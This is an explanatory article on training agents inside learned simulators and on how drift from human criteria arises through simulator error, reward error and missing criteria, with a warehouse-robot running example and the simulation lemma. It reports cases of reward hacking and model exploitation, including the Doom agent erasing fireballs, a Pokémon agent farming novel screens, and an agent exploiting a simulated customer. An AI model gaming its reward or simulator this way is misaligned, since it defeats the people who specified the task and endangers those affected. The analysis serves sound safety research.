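# Keeping agents aligned with human criteria when they train in learned simulators

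## Training an agent inside a learned simulator

A learned simulator, or world model, is a neural network that predicts what happens next, given a situation and an action. Developers train it on recordings of robots at work, people playing video games, or software agents clicking through websites. Another model, the agent, can then practise inside the simulator. The agent picks an action, the simulator predicts the result, and the agent picks again. Each such sequence is a simulated rollout, and a developer can produce thousands of them without running the agent in the real environment, where it will eventually work.

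Training in a learned simulator saves money and avoids accidents, but it also creates a problem for alignment, the effort to make an AI system's behaviour match what people want from it. The agent learns whatever scores well in the simulator. If the simulator or the score departs from what people want, training can push the agent's behaviour away from their wishes. This movement, called drift, can grow or become permanent because each round of training builds on the one before.

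### States, actions and rewards in a warehouse

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. An example of such an agent is a warehouse robot that must move boxes quickly without coming close to people.

The state is the complete condition of the warehouse at one moment: where the robot, the boxes and the workers are, and how fast each is moving. As World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) explains, an agent gets only observations, such as camera images, which show part of the state. An action is a motor command, issued, say, every tenth of a second. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training changes it. After every step the robot receives a numerical reward. Here it might be +1 when a box reaches its shelf, with a small deduction for each step the robot spends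 within 1.5 metres of a person. The reward is someone's attempt to express the human criteria, speed and distance from people, as a number.

Training does not aim at the next reward but at the return, a sum of all the rewards to come in which later ones count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. According to Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, it keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no end, and it favours early rewards, which encourages the agent to act quickly. 1−γ can also be read as the chance that the task ends at the next step, so the agent in effect plans for about 1/(1−γ) steps, called its effective horizon. In Murphy's example, steps of a tenth of a second and γ = 0.95 give a horizon of 20 steps, or two seconds. That is far too short for a robot that needs half a minute to reach its shelf. Raising γ to 0.997 extends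 the horizon to about 333 steps, or 33 seconds.

Suppose two routes lead to the same shelf. The short one takes 20 seconds, including one second, about halfway along, beside a worker who is packing. The long one takes 26 seconds and passes nobody. At γ = 0.997, the delivery is worth 0.997²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55 by the short route and 0.997²⁶⁰ ≈ 0.46 by the long one. The ten steps beside the worker reduce the short route's value by about 7.3 times the deduction per step. With a deduction of 0.01, the short route still scores higher, 0.475 to 0.458, but with a deduction of 0.02 its score falls to 0.402, so the long route scores higher. A difference of 0.01 in a hand-set number therefore determines whether the robot passes close to the worker.

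### One round of training

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the whole loop on a real robot arm, which had to stack blocks, open books, wipe marker off a whiteboard, scoop snacks into a bowl and draw circles. They started from three pretrained models: a policy, a video simulator called Ctrl-World, and a judge. The policy is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The judge is a general-purpose vision-language model that assesses from a video of an attempt whether the robot carried out the instruction.

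In each round, the current policy first controls the real robot arm for a limited number of attempts, and the experimenters mark each one a success or a failure when they reset the robot. They then refit the simulator to recordings of these attempts, mixing in older robot data so that it does not overfit to the few new videos. In the first round they also fine-tune the judge model on the success and failure marks, because they found it too inaccurate without fine-tuning.

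Next, the policy practices in the simulator, which takes less effort than practicing on the real arm. Starting from a real recorded scene, it proposes a short series of movements, and the simulator generates video of what should happen next. The policy responds to that video with more movements, and the cycle repeats until the attempt ends. The judge model counts an attempt as successful if the probability it gives to "yes" passes a threshold, which developers can raise to make the judge stricter or lower to make it more lenient. The policy then trains to imitate only the successful attempts, both real and simulated. The next round starts with the improved policy on the real arm. In this closed-loop training, the current policy generates the experience that it, and often the simulator, will learn from next.

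For the warehouse, a round might mean a few days of supervised driving followed by a night of simulated deliveries.

Guo and colleagues' final policies succeeded 39.2 percentage points more often than the policy they started with. The researchers attribute 11.6 of those points to simulated rollouts, which leaves the larger share to real attempts. The simulator helped mostly by extending the real data, which people still had to collect.

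Many systems update the policy with reinforcement learning instead of imitating successes. Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when they lead to a better return than expected and less likely when they lead to a worse one. The rest of the round stays the same.

### Frozen and refitted simulators

Some developers skip the step of returning to the real environment. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent for the video game Minecraft. Its developers trained a video simulator and a reward model on a fixed set of recorded play, then froze the simulator while the policy practised in it. They used a γ of 0.997, the value borrowed above for the robot. The policy never played the actual game during training, but Dreamer 4 became the first agent trained only on recordings to obtain diamonds, a task that takes more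 than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

The word "online" can be confusing here because it has two senses. In reinforcement learning it usually describes an agent that learns from fresh experience generated by its current policy rather than from a fixed dataset. A policy trained inside a learned simulator always gets fresh rollouts, but these need not involve the real environment. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, describe their system, DreamGym, as online training, though its purely simulated form uses no real interactions. Hafner and colleagues train their policy in much the same way but call it offline, because they reserve "online" for contact with the actual game. The rounds on the robot arm are online in both senses.

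A better question to ask about any such system is whether the simulator receives new real data while the policy is changing. Without new data, a mistake about how boxes slide or how workers move persists throughout training. New data come from the situations the current policy reaches, which gives the simulator some chance of being corrected there.

DreamGym falls between the two. Before each prediction, its simulator looks up similar past episodes in a store that starts with real recordings and fills up with simulated ones as training proceeds. The simulator's inputs therefore change without any new real data.

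### Why developers simulate

The first reason to train an agent in a learned simulator is that training in the real environment is slow and laborious. Learning by trial and error can take an enormous number of trials, and Guo and colleagues note that on a real robot, a person has to reset the scene and watch the machine throughout. Websites and office software have no physical scene to reset, but Chen and colleagues point out that virtual machines are slow, pages change from day to day, and there is no reliable way to restore a site to its earlier state. Using a learned simulator on one set of realistic web tasks, they cut training effort, counting both sampling time and GPU hours, to between a third and a fifth of what training on the real sites took.

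Safety is another reason to train in a simulator. Hafner and colleagues observe that letting a partly trained agent act in the physical world is often unsafe, and some software actions, such as deleting an item on a live website, cannot be undone. Early in training, the warehouse robot's policy is bad, so it sometimes drives at people. The robot has to learn about near misses, but no one would let it learn from real ones.

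Chen and colleagues go further and argue that agent training does not require a perfectly realistic environment, only experience that is varied, informative and causally sound. Their results, given below, support this fairly well for completing tasks, but the argument seems much weaker for limits that matter only rarely. For example, an environment can be realistic enough to teach a robot where the shelves are but useless for teaching it how a startled worker behaves.

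### Video simulators

Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, announced Genie 4, currently the most prominent video simulator, on 27 October 2026. It generates video and sound in real time from a text description or an image, while the user moves the camera, changes the weather or adds characters with further prompts. According to Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as its predecessor, Genie 3. The developer's product page, Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, lists only about one minute of continuous interaction. Either duration is long enough for one delivery in the warehouse but too short for a shift.

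Google DeepMind proposes Genie 4 as a place where agents can learn new skills, such as SIMA, the line of game-playing agents that includes SIMA 2. It is also trying the model with its robotics system, though it presents this as an early exploration and gives no success rates. The limits it lists matter for a robot that works among people, because objects can change or vanish as a simulation continues, and modelling how several independent agents interact is still an unsolved research problem.

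World Labs, which builds such models itself, distinguishes renderers from simulators. A renderer outputs what a viewer would see, and its makers judge it by how convincing it looks. A simulator in the strict sense outputs the state of the world, with geometry and physics accurate enough for a program to compute on. World Labs classes Genie 3 and one of its own products as renderers, and says renderers can't be trusted to train a robot. That may be too severe, since Dreamer 4 learned its skills from a model that predicts video. But Hafner and colleagues had to build a simulator for one game to do this, and they say general video models like Genie 3 still struggle with the precise physics of objects.

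A video simulator predicts images without scoring the agent's behavior. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind’s Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* quotes Google as saying that Genie 3 "is not aware of the agent's goal" and only simulates the future from the agent's actions. The reward therefore has to come from elsewhere. The robot arm experiments use a judge model, and Dreamer 4 uses a learned reward model.

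Keeping the goal away from the simulator is a sensible precaution. Hafner and colleagues deliberately blocked information about the current task from reaching Dreamer 4's predictions, so that only actions could influence what happened next. In the Genie 4 robotics demonstration, by contrast, a Gemini model writes a step-by-step plan for the task and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions while it renders. This makes the video coherent, but it also means that the video may show a robot picking up a box partly because the caption describes it doing so. A policy that learned from such video could get credit for movements that would have missed the box.

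### Language models as simulators

For an agent that works through text, another language model can simulate the environment. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of the field by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), defines a text world model as one that takes a state and a candidate action and returns the resulting text, such as a webpage, a terminal output, a tool's response or a user's reply. The survey orders the sources of training data for these models from recordings of real environments, which are the most realistic and expensive, to episodes made up entirely by a language model, which are the least realistic and cheapest.

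DreamGym is near the realistic end. Chen and colleagues trained a language model on public recordings of agents using websites and similar environments. Given the task, the history so far and a few similar episodes, the model reasons in writing about what the agent's action would do, then outputs the next state and the reward, which is 1 if the agent has completed the task at the final step and 0 otherwise. Each state is a summary, such as a clean list of the elements on a shopping page without the underlying code. This saves computation, but the agent cannot learn to pay attention to anything the summary leaves out.

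One experiment compared policies trained wholly in DreamGym with policies trained by the same algorithm on 80,000 real steps. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the agent, success on WebShop, a mock online store, was 63.9% after simulated training and 65.0% after real training. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, it was 66.3% after simulated training and 70.9% after real training. On WebArena, whose realistic websites are hard to train on directly, simulated training did better, at 9.1% against 6.1%, but both rates were low. Adding just 5,000 real steps after the simulated training raised success on WebShop to 75.0%, well above either method alone.

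Simia-RL works from far less. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini the specifications of the available tools, the format of their replies, the conversation so far and one sample episode, and had it generate the rest. At the end, the same o4-mini judges whether the agent succeeded and awards 1 for success or 0 for failure. In one of the paper's examples, an airline agent looks up a customer whose record the simulator does not have, so the simulator reasons that it should fill in plausible data and produces an email address, a street address, a date of birth and a credit card.

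On OfficeBench, a test of office work across several applications, a 7-billion-parameter model did better when trained in simulation than when trained in the real software. It completed 64.7% of two-application tasks after training in simulation and 60.8% after training in the real software. On three-application tasks, the figures were 34.5% and 28.6%. The proposed explanation is that the simulator gives more helpful feedback. In one case, the real software returned a fixed error message, while the simulator, o4-mini, returned a message explaining that a proposed meeting overlapped with a lunch break, so the agent could adjust. Such explanations help the agent learn, but it won't receive them in the environment where it will work. The Simia researchers warn that simulation may introduce biases relative to real deployments.

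When the same model predicts outcomes and scores them, one error can also affect both steps. For example, o4-mini can report that a command worked when the real tool would reject it, and then mark the task complete. For the robot arm, the judge model is at least a separate network, trained on human marks of real attempts.

### Where behaviour and human wishes part

With the deduction at 0.02, the longer of the two routes through the warehouse is the better choice. Training can still send the robot past the worker in three ways.

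The simulator may predict wrongly. Suppose it was trained mostly on footage of workers stepping back when a robot approaches, so it shows this worker moving away after three steps instead of ten. The short route now gets the highest score, about 0.50. The policy benefits from the simulator's error about what happens, which is called model exploitation. Such over-optimistic errors are common. Guo and colleagues attribute the over-optimism of existing robot simulators to their training data, which consist largely of successful demonstrations. One result is false success, in which a simulated rollout scores as successful although the same actions would fail in reality.

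The error may instead be in the reward. Suppose the simulator correctly shows the worker staying put, but a shelf half hides her and the judge model does not detect her. The judge model deducts nothing, so the short route again scores highest. A policy that gains reward from a scoring mistake is reward hacking, and even a perfect simulator would not prevent it.

The remaining possibility is that nobody expressed the criterion. A robot might rush up behind workers at full speed and stop just outside a metre and a half. Even if the simulator is accurate and the score is correct by its own rule, the workers would hate this. Murphy illustrates the problem with a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an agent rewarded for making paper clips turns the whole world into a paper clip factory because the user forgot to rule out, among other things, killing people. Murphy classes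 this as reward hacking too, but it deserves separate treatment because the remedy is different. Real recordings can correct a simulator and human labels can correct a judge model, but neither can correct for a criterion missing from the data. The success marks in the robot arm experiments, for example, record whether the task got done but not how.

Developers can often tell the three problems apart by running the policy's chosen actions in the real environment under human supervision. If the outcome differs from the simulated one, the simulator is wrong. If the outcome matches but the score doesn't follow the rule as written, the reward is wrong. If the prediction and the score are both correct and the people watching still object, the rule leaves out something they forgot to ask for.

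## How a policy comes to exploit a simulator's errors

A learned simulator can predict nearly all of its training data correctly and still produce a policy that fails in the real environment. Training reinforces whatever scores well, and an error that makes an action look better than it is raises the score just as a real advantage would. The policy can therefore learn to exploit errors without any instruction to look for them. The damage depends on how large the errors become over a rollout, how far the policy strays from the simulator's training data, and how strongly training optimizes the score.

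### Errors grow along a rollout

A simulator predicts one step at a time. To produce a longer rollout, it takes each prediction as the starting point for the next. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) writes this as the same function f applied over and over:

ŝ = f(… f(f(s₀, a₀), a₁) …)

Here s₀ is the starting state, a₀ and a₁ are the first actions, and ŝ is the predicted state at the end. Only s₀ is a real state, so every later step starts from a predicted state that is already slightly wrong.

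How fast the error grows depends on two numbers, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. One is ε, the largest error the simulator makes in a single step. The other is L, the most by which a step can multiply an error that is already there. After H steps, the total error is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply εH when L is exactly 1.

Suppose the warehouse simulator adds 1 millimetre of error to a worker's position every tenth of a second. The short route takes 20 seconds, or 200 steps. If L is 1, the worker ends up at most 20 centimetres from her true position, which hardly matters. If L is 1.02, the limit is about 2.6 metres, which is too large for the simulator to show reliably whether the robot came within 1.5 metres of her. If L is 0.98, earlier errors shrink at each step and the total stays below 5 centimetres. These are worst cases, since errors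 in different directions partly cancel. All three simulators would look equally good in a test that checks one step at a time.

Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, measured this growth for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. One simulator, trained on 10,000 steps of movement, had an average error of 0.13 after one step, in units of each measurement's standard deviation. The error was 0.21 after eight steps, 0.43 after 100 and 8.3 after 368 (about seven seconds of walking), which is too large for the predictions to be useful for training a policy. Singh also found that simulators trained only to predict the next step were slightly more accurate one step ahead than those trained with the standard recipe, but had 2.6 times the error after two seconds.

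Language models that simulate text environments also accumulate errors. Li and colleagues' survey of text world models cites single-step accuracy of about 99% in structured environments such as ALFWorld. If mistakes were independent, a 50-step episode would have only a 61% chance of containing none. A single mistake can also make every later step wrong. For example, once the simulator reports that a locked drawer is open, the agent takes things out of it. *WoVR* (2026) describes how accumulated errors can lead to false success in robot simulators.

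Compounding does not favour the policy by itself, since a large error can make a policy look worse as easily as better.

### The policy leaves the data

A simulator is most reliable in situations like those in its data. The data show what happened under whichever policy was acting when they were collected, and training then changes the policy.

In an audit of the Robotic World Model, a simulator, Singh used a recording its developers had released of 200 seconds of steady trotting without a fall. Singh trained three simulators on the recording and then trained a policy inside each. The policies fell in at most 0.2% of attempts in the learned simulators, but they fell in all 80 attempts in a conventional physics simulator, which stood in for the real robot. A policy trained in the developers' own simulator fell in only 10% of its attempts, yet its simulated return was 2.07, lower than the other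 three policies' 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79.

The failing policies had moved into situations 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recording than those a competent policy visits. The recording showed only flawless walking, with no falls, so the simulators almost never predicted one. The exact numbers may not carry over to other robots, because Singh tested one gait on flat ground, without hardware, and the rebuilt simulators lacked a safeguard that the developers' system uses. But many simulators have the same gap in their data.

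Robot-arm simulators, which learn largely from successful demonstrations, are an example. *GroundedDream* (2026) compared several versions of one policy and found that Ctrl-World, the video simulator used in the robot arm experiments above, overestimated success most for the weaker versions. A policy is usually weakest at the start of training, so that is when such a simulator overestimates its success most.

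When an agent trains with simulated users, the problem appears once it interacts with real ones. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* that a language model playing a user tends to be predictable and cooperative, while people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. An assistant can finish training without encountering any of these behaviors.

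### Training selects errors in its favour

Suppose a developer has many worthless policies, each with a true value of 0. The simulator's estimate of each policy's value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the developer keeps the policy with the highest estimate, and that policy probably has an unusually large error in its favour. Suppose there is also one good policy with a true value of 2, which the simulator happens to rate correctly.

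| Worthless policies | Average predicted value of the best-looking one | Its true value | Chance that it outscores the good policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 | 21% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0 | more than 99.9% |

Searching over more policies makes the result worse. The developer usually picks the good policy when there are ten worthless alternatives, but almost never when there are a thousand, even though the simulator is equally accurate in both cases.

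Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, confirm that the expected disappointment (predicted value minus true value) shrinks as the options' true values move apart. If the true values of 1,000 policies also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking policy has a predicted value of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3, so half of the apparent gain is real. If the simulator's errors are three times as large as the real differences, the predicted value is about 10 and the true value about 1. A policy with an inflated score can therefore still be good, but the larger the errors, the less reliably the score indicates its true value.

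Unlike this calculation, real training adjusts one policy gradually instead of drawing thousands at random. Similar policies share many of the same errors, so 1,000 updates amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent draws. But training can also amplify an error. If a slightly odd movement earns extra reward, the next update makes the movement odder, which takes the policy further from the data, where errors tend to be larger. This amplification probably matters more than the similarity between policies, and it would explain why Singh's failing policies combined high simulated returns with situations so far from the recording.

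This is also why a simulator can pass an ordinary accuracy test and still mislead a policy. The test uses recorded actions, which weren't chosen to exploit the simulator's errors. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) notes that optimising a policy inside a simulator can reveal errors that passive validation misses.

### Putting out fireballs in Doom

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave an early and still very clear demonstration. It used a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 counts as solving the task.

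A random policy first played 10,000 games. From recordings of these games, one network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. The trained policy had only 1,088 adjustable numbers. It was trained entirely inside the simulator with an evolutionary method, which tries many variants of a policy and moves towards the ones that survive longest.

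In early runs, the policy found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from shooting during some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent moved in a way that made it vanish, which no movement does in the real game. Unlike a player, the policy also received the simulator's internal memory as input. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that this let it find ways to manipulate that memory directly.

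Ha and Schmidhuber used randomness to make the simulator's errors harder to exploit. The simulator outputs probabilities for several possible next frames and draws one of them. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At a low temperature the simulator nearly always picks the most likely frame, and at a high one it often picks others. They trained policies at five temperatures and tested the policy from each in 100 real games. The figures after the ± signs show how much the scores varied.

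| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

A random policy scores 210 ± 108 in the real game, so the policies with nearly perfect simulated scores did slightly worse than random.

At a temperature of 0.10, the most likely outcome was always that the monsters did not shoot, so no fireballs appeared whatever the agent did. A policy can survive in such a simulator without using a trick or learning to dodge.

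Higher temperatures helped because fireballs appeared and because the same movement no longer always had the same result. A trick that depends on the simulator responding in one exact way then fails often, while dodging works against most fireballs. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulator was harder than the game, and the policy scored better in the game than in training. At 1.30, excessive randomness made it hard to learn anything, since fireballs moved erratically and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason. The score in the game dropped by about a third, although the policy took fewer risks and its results varied much less.

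A developer relying only on the simulated scores would have chosen 0.10. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting only by playing the real game, so this remedy needs some access to the real environment. Randomness also can't produce an event the simulator has never learned. In the warehouse, it would help only if the simulator gave some probability to the worker staying where she is.

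### Learning to handle one simulated customer

*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in language agents that handle customer requests. The agent talks to a customer and edits a database, for example to change a booking. The database is ordinary software that rejects any change that breaks the company's rules. The reward comes from comparing the database's contents with the correct result, so there is no judge model to fool. Only the customer is simulated, by the language model DeepSeek-V3.2.

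The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice on the same subset of tasks, without the usual first stage of imitating good examples. In one run, the simulated customer had a temperature of 0.1, so it phrased its replies much the same way each time. In the other, the temperature was 1.0 and the replies varied more. They tested both agents on τ²-Bench, a set of customer service tasks in retail, airlines and telecoms. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in some tests, as it had in training. In others, the customer was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which neither agent had trained with.

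During training, the agent with the predictable customer gained reward faster and reached a higher level than the agent with the more varied customer. The first agent also kept its high benchmark scores as long as DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, this agent's scores rose at first and then fell. On the retail tasks, they peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply. The second agent's scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and eventually overtook the first agent's.

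Zeng and colleagues conclude that the first agent had learned to exploit its customer, for instance with phrasings that draw out extra hints. Because the reward was exact, the agent did complete its training tasks, but probably with help that another customer would not give. The curves don't fully establish this explanation, since they would look much the same if the agent had become used to a narrow range of replies and forgotten how to deal with others. In either case, the training reward no longer indicated how the agent would do with anyone else. GPT-4.1 is also a simulated customer, so the experiment doesn't show how well the agent would have served real people.

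Suh and colleagues tested trained assistants with people. They trained a small assistant in conversations with a language model prompted to play a user, and judge models scored the conversations. With that simulated user, the assistant's score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Then 283 people worked on writing tasks with pairs of assistants and chose the response they preferred at each turn. They preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is about chance. A second assistant, trained with a simulator fine-tuned on messages from real users, was preferred to the untrained one 58.1% of the time. Both assistants were trained from the same starting model with the same judge models, so the difference came from the simulated user.

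More varied simulated users helped here too, but less than realistic ones. On WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations, the assistant trained with the basic role-player beat the untrained assistant 55.4% of the time. Giving the role-player real opening messages and a range of personas raised this to 61.3%, and the fine-tuned simulator raised it to 68.4%. A more capable language model is evidently not a more accurate simulated user, since using a larger one as the role-player brought no significant gain. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports a similar result with a newer model, GPT-5.5. Agents trained with it did worse than agents trained with a purpose-built simulated user when tested with each of nine user models that were new to them.

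### Exploitation, reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

The warehouse robot gained score because its simulator showed the worker stepping back too soon, which is an example of model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines model exploitation as a case where one policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in the real environment.

Reward hacking meant gaining score from a judge model that failed to detect her behind a shelf. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a real case from the game Pokémon Red. A developer rewarded an agent for every new-looking screen to encourage exploration. The agent stayed in the starting town and watched the animated water and flowers, which kept producing new images. The game was running correctly, and the fault was in the reward.

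Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the simulator and the reward are both correct throughout training. The policy learns a goal that fits everything it met in training but fails elsewhere. Suppose every worker in a delivery robot's training rollouts wears an orange vest. Avoiding people and avoiding orange vests then earn the same reward, so training can't favour one over the other. If the robot learns to avoid vests, it can still steer skilfully and deliver its box when a visitor in a grey coat walks in, but it may pass 30 centimetres from her.

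Comparing real and simulated outcomes exposes a faulty simulator or reward, and it also identifies misgeneralisation. If a developer recreates the incident in the simulator and it produces the same events as in reality, with a low score, the robot misgeneralised. Training would have corrected the behaviour if the situation had come up, but it never did.

Exploitation, reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation need different remedies. Further training in the same simulator tends to strengthen the first two, because both earn reward. It does little about goal misgeneralisation until someone adds visitors without vests. Adding them may require new recordings, because a simulator trained only on recordings of people in orange vests may not correctly predict what a visitor in a grey coat does.

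Researchers don't all use these terms in the same way. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) calls it reward hacking when a policy takes advantage of agreeable simulated users. The terms overlap here because a simulated user's approval can be both an event in the conversation and a reason for a high score. Dharna and colleagues separate faults in the objective from faults in the environment, but one of their cases could count as either. In a game of hide-and-seek on an endless plain, the hiders learned to grab a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers changed both the environment and the reward, adding boundaries to the plain and a penalty for leaving the play area.

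### When exploitation breaks a human criterion

Often the only harm from exploitation is poor performance. The Doom agent died quickly in the real game, and Suh and colleagues' first assistant was no better than before. In such cases the developer has wasted the training, and testing the agent on the task itself reveals the problem.

A policy that exploits a simulator's errors can violate a human criterion when the simulator is wrong about something the criterion depends on, such as where a worker is standing. Such errors are especially likely because people try to prevent accidents, so recordings contain few accidents. Singh used an extreme case, a recording of a robot that never fell. A warehouse that has always kept its robots away from people has almost no data on how people react when a robot comes too close.

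Such a policy can also do better on the task. The short route is six seconds quicker, so a robot that wrongly expects the worker to step back delivers its boxes faster. The route is the worse choice only because of the time the robot spends beside the worker. A manager who counts deliveries would see an improvement, and someone would have to measure the distance between the robot and the workers to find the problem.

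The same can happen in conversation. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* mentions simulated users that agree with the model's errors. An agent that trains with such users may not be penalized for false statements. If it later gives a real customer the wrong departure gate, the customer will be annoyed and complain to the company. But if it wrongly tells customers they have no right to a refund, some will believe it and lose money, and the company's records will show only that the conversation ended without a dispute.

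## What can be proved about exploitation

A developer who finds a policy exploiting a simulator can collect more data and train a more accurate simulator. Mathematical results show how much this can help. The simulation lemma, a standard theorem of reinforcement learning, bounds the gap between a policy's simulated and real scores. Results from 2026 show that almost every imperfect simulator ranks some policies in the wrong order. They also give a planning horizon within which the simulator cannot misrank policies by a large margin.

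### The simulation lemma

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the lemma in 2002, in work on how an agent should explore an unfamiliar environment. It compares a policy's value (its expected return) in the simulator with its value in reality. The simplest version assumes a finite number of states, a correct reward function, and a reward between 0 and 1 at every step.

The bound depends on the effective horizon, h = 1/(1−γ), and on the simulator's error, δ. The horizon is also the highest possible value, because a policy that earned 1 at every step would have a return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = h. The error δ is the share of probability that the simulator gives to the wrong next states, measured for the state and action where that share is largest. If a worker steps back 30% of the time and the simulator puts the chance at 40%, the error there is 0.1. For the real value V and the simulated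 value V̂ of the same policy, the lemma is

|V − V̂| ≤ γδh²

The proof takes a few lines. Let D be the largest gap between V and V̂ from any starting state. After one step, up to δ of the probability is on the wrong next state, which can change the value of everything that follows by at most h. Even from the right next state, the two values can still differ by up to D. Both effects come one step later, so γ discounts them:

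D ≤ γ(δh + D)

Moving γD to the left gives D(1−γ) ≤ γδh, and dividing by 1−γ gives D ≤ γδh². The horizon h is squared because the simulator can err at each of about h steps, and each error can add up to h to D.

At the warehouse robot's γ of 0.997, h is about 333. An error of 0.001 allows a gap of 111, a third of the highest possible value. An error of 0.01 allows a gap of 1,108, more than three times the highest possible value, so the lemma rules out nothing.

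Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the slack in this proof. It lets the simulator misplace another δ of probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and simulated distributions still overlap. At least a fraction 1−δ of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1−δ)ᵗ remains after t steps. This gives

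|V − V̂| ≤ γδh² / (1 + γδh)

For an error of 0.01, the limit drops from 1,108 to 256, and for 0.001 it drops from 111 to 83. No general bound can be lower, because Lobel and Parr constructed a case that reaches this one exactly. In the real environment, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, while in the simulator it has a probability δ at each step of falling into a state that gives no reward. Swapping the two environments gives a simulator that overestimates the policy's value by the same amount.

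The lemma also limits the harm from training in the simulator. The policy with the highest simulated value can fall short of the best real policy by at most twice the bound, since the simulator may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the selected one. If the reward is also wrong, by up to ε_R per step, the original lemma adds ε_R·h to the bound. The limit grows linearly with the horizon for reward errors and quadratically for prediction errors.

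Ahmed and Khalil (2026), in *Memphis*, proved a version of the bound for language agents. In their environment, a language model plays two workers in Cairo, along with the shops and traffic around them, and the agent has to get the workers to build desk lamps. The state is the whole history of messages, payments and deliveries, so the proof need not assume that a summary of the present is enough to predict what comes next. Their bound adds up the simulator's errors at each step, weighted by how often this agent gets into each situation in reality, rather than using only the single worst error. A mistake about a shop that the agent never contacts therefore adds nothing to the bound. They did not estimate the individual errors, so they could not use the bound to calculate how far their own scores might be off.

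### Ranking policies in the wrong order

Training depends on comparisons more than on absolute values. A simulator that undervalues every policy by ten points still leads training to the best one. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, tested this with 45 policies that made a simulated cheetah run and 45 that made a simulated figure walk. Over 500-step rollouts, a learned simulator correctly ordered roughly 98% of the pairs of cheetah policies and 90% of the pairs of walking policies.

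Model exploitation, in its formal sense, concerns the remaining pairs. Bhamidipaty and colleagues, in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, call a simulator exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

where J is the value in reality and Ĵ the value in the simulator. The two warehouse routes are such a pair: the long one is better in reality, but the short one scores higher in the simulator where the worker steps back too soon.

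The main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning that the set includes a policy whose action probabilities can all change slightly, in any combination, without leaving the set. On such a set, every simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does, including ties, or, trivially, all policies have the same value in the simulator or in reality.

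The theorem shows that if a simulator ranks policies differently from reality, the differences cannot be limited to ties, where the simulator fails to distinguish a good policy from a slightly better one. The simulator must put some worse policy ahead of a better one. This may sound circular, since any difference in ranking is an error, but the theorem establishes which kind of error must occur.

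In the proof, a policy is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state. A policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in these probabilities, so it varies smoothly with them. At every policy, the real value and the simulated value each have a gradient, which points in the direction of fastest improvement.

Suppose a warehouse robot's policy has only two adjustable probabilities: how often it speeds up in empty aisles and how often it slows down at blind corners. In the simulator, a small increase in the first raises the policy's value by 2 units, and the same increase in the second raises it by 1. In reality, the gains are 1 and 2. Each increase helps in both settings, but raising the first probability and lowering the second by that same small amount raises the simulated value by 1 unit and lowers the real value by 1. The new policy therefore ranks above the old one in the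 simulator but below it in reality.

A pair like this exists wherever the two gradients point in different directions, even if the angle between them is small. The open subset contains no such pair only if the gradients point the same way throughout it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that, for ratios of polynomials, gradients that point the same way throughout any open subset do so everywhere, in which case the simulator ranks all policies correctly.

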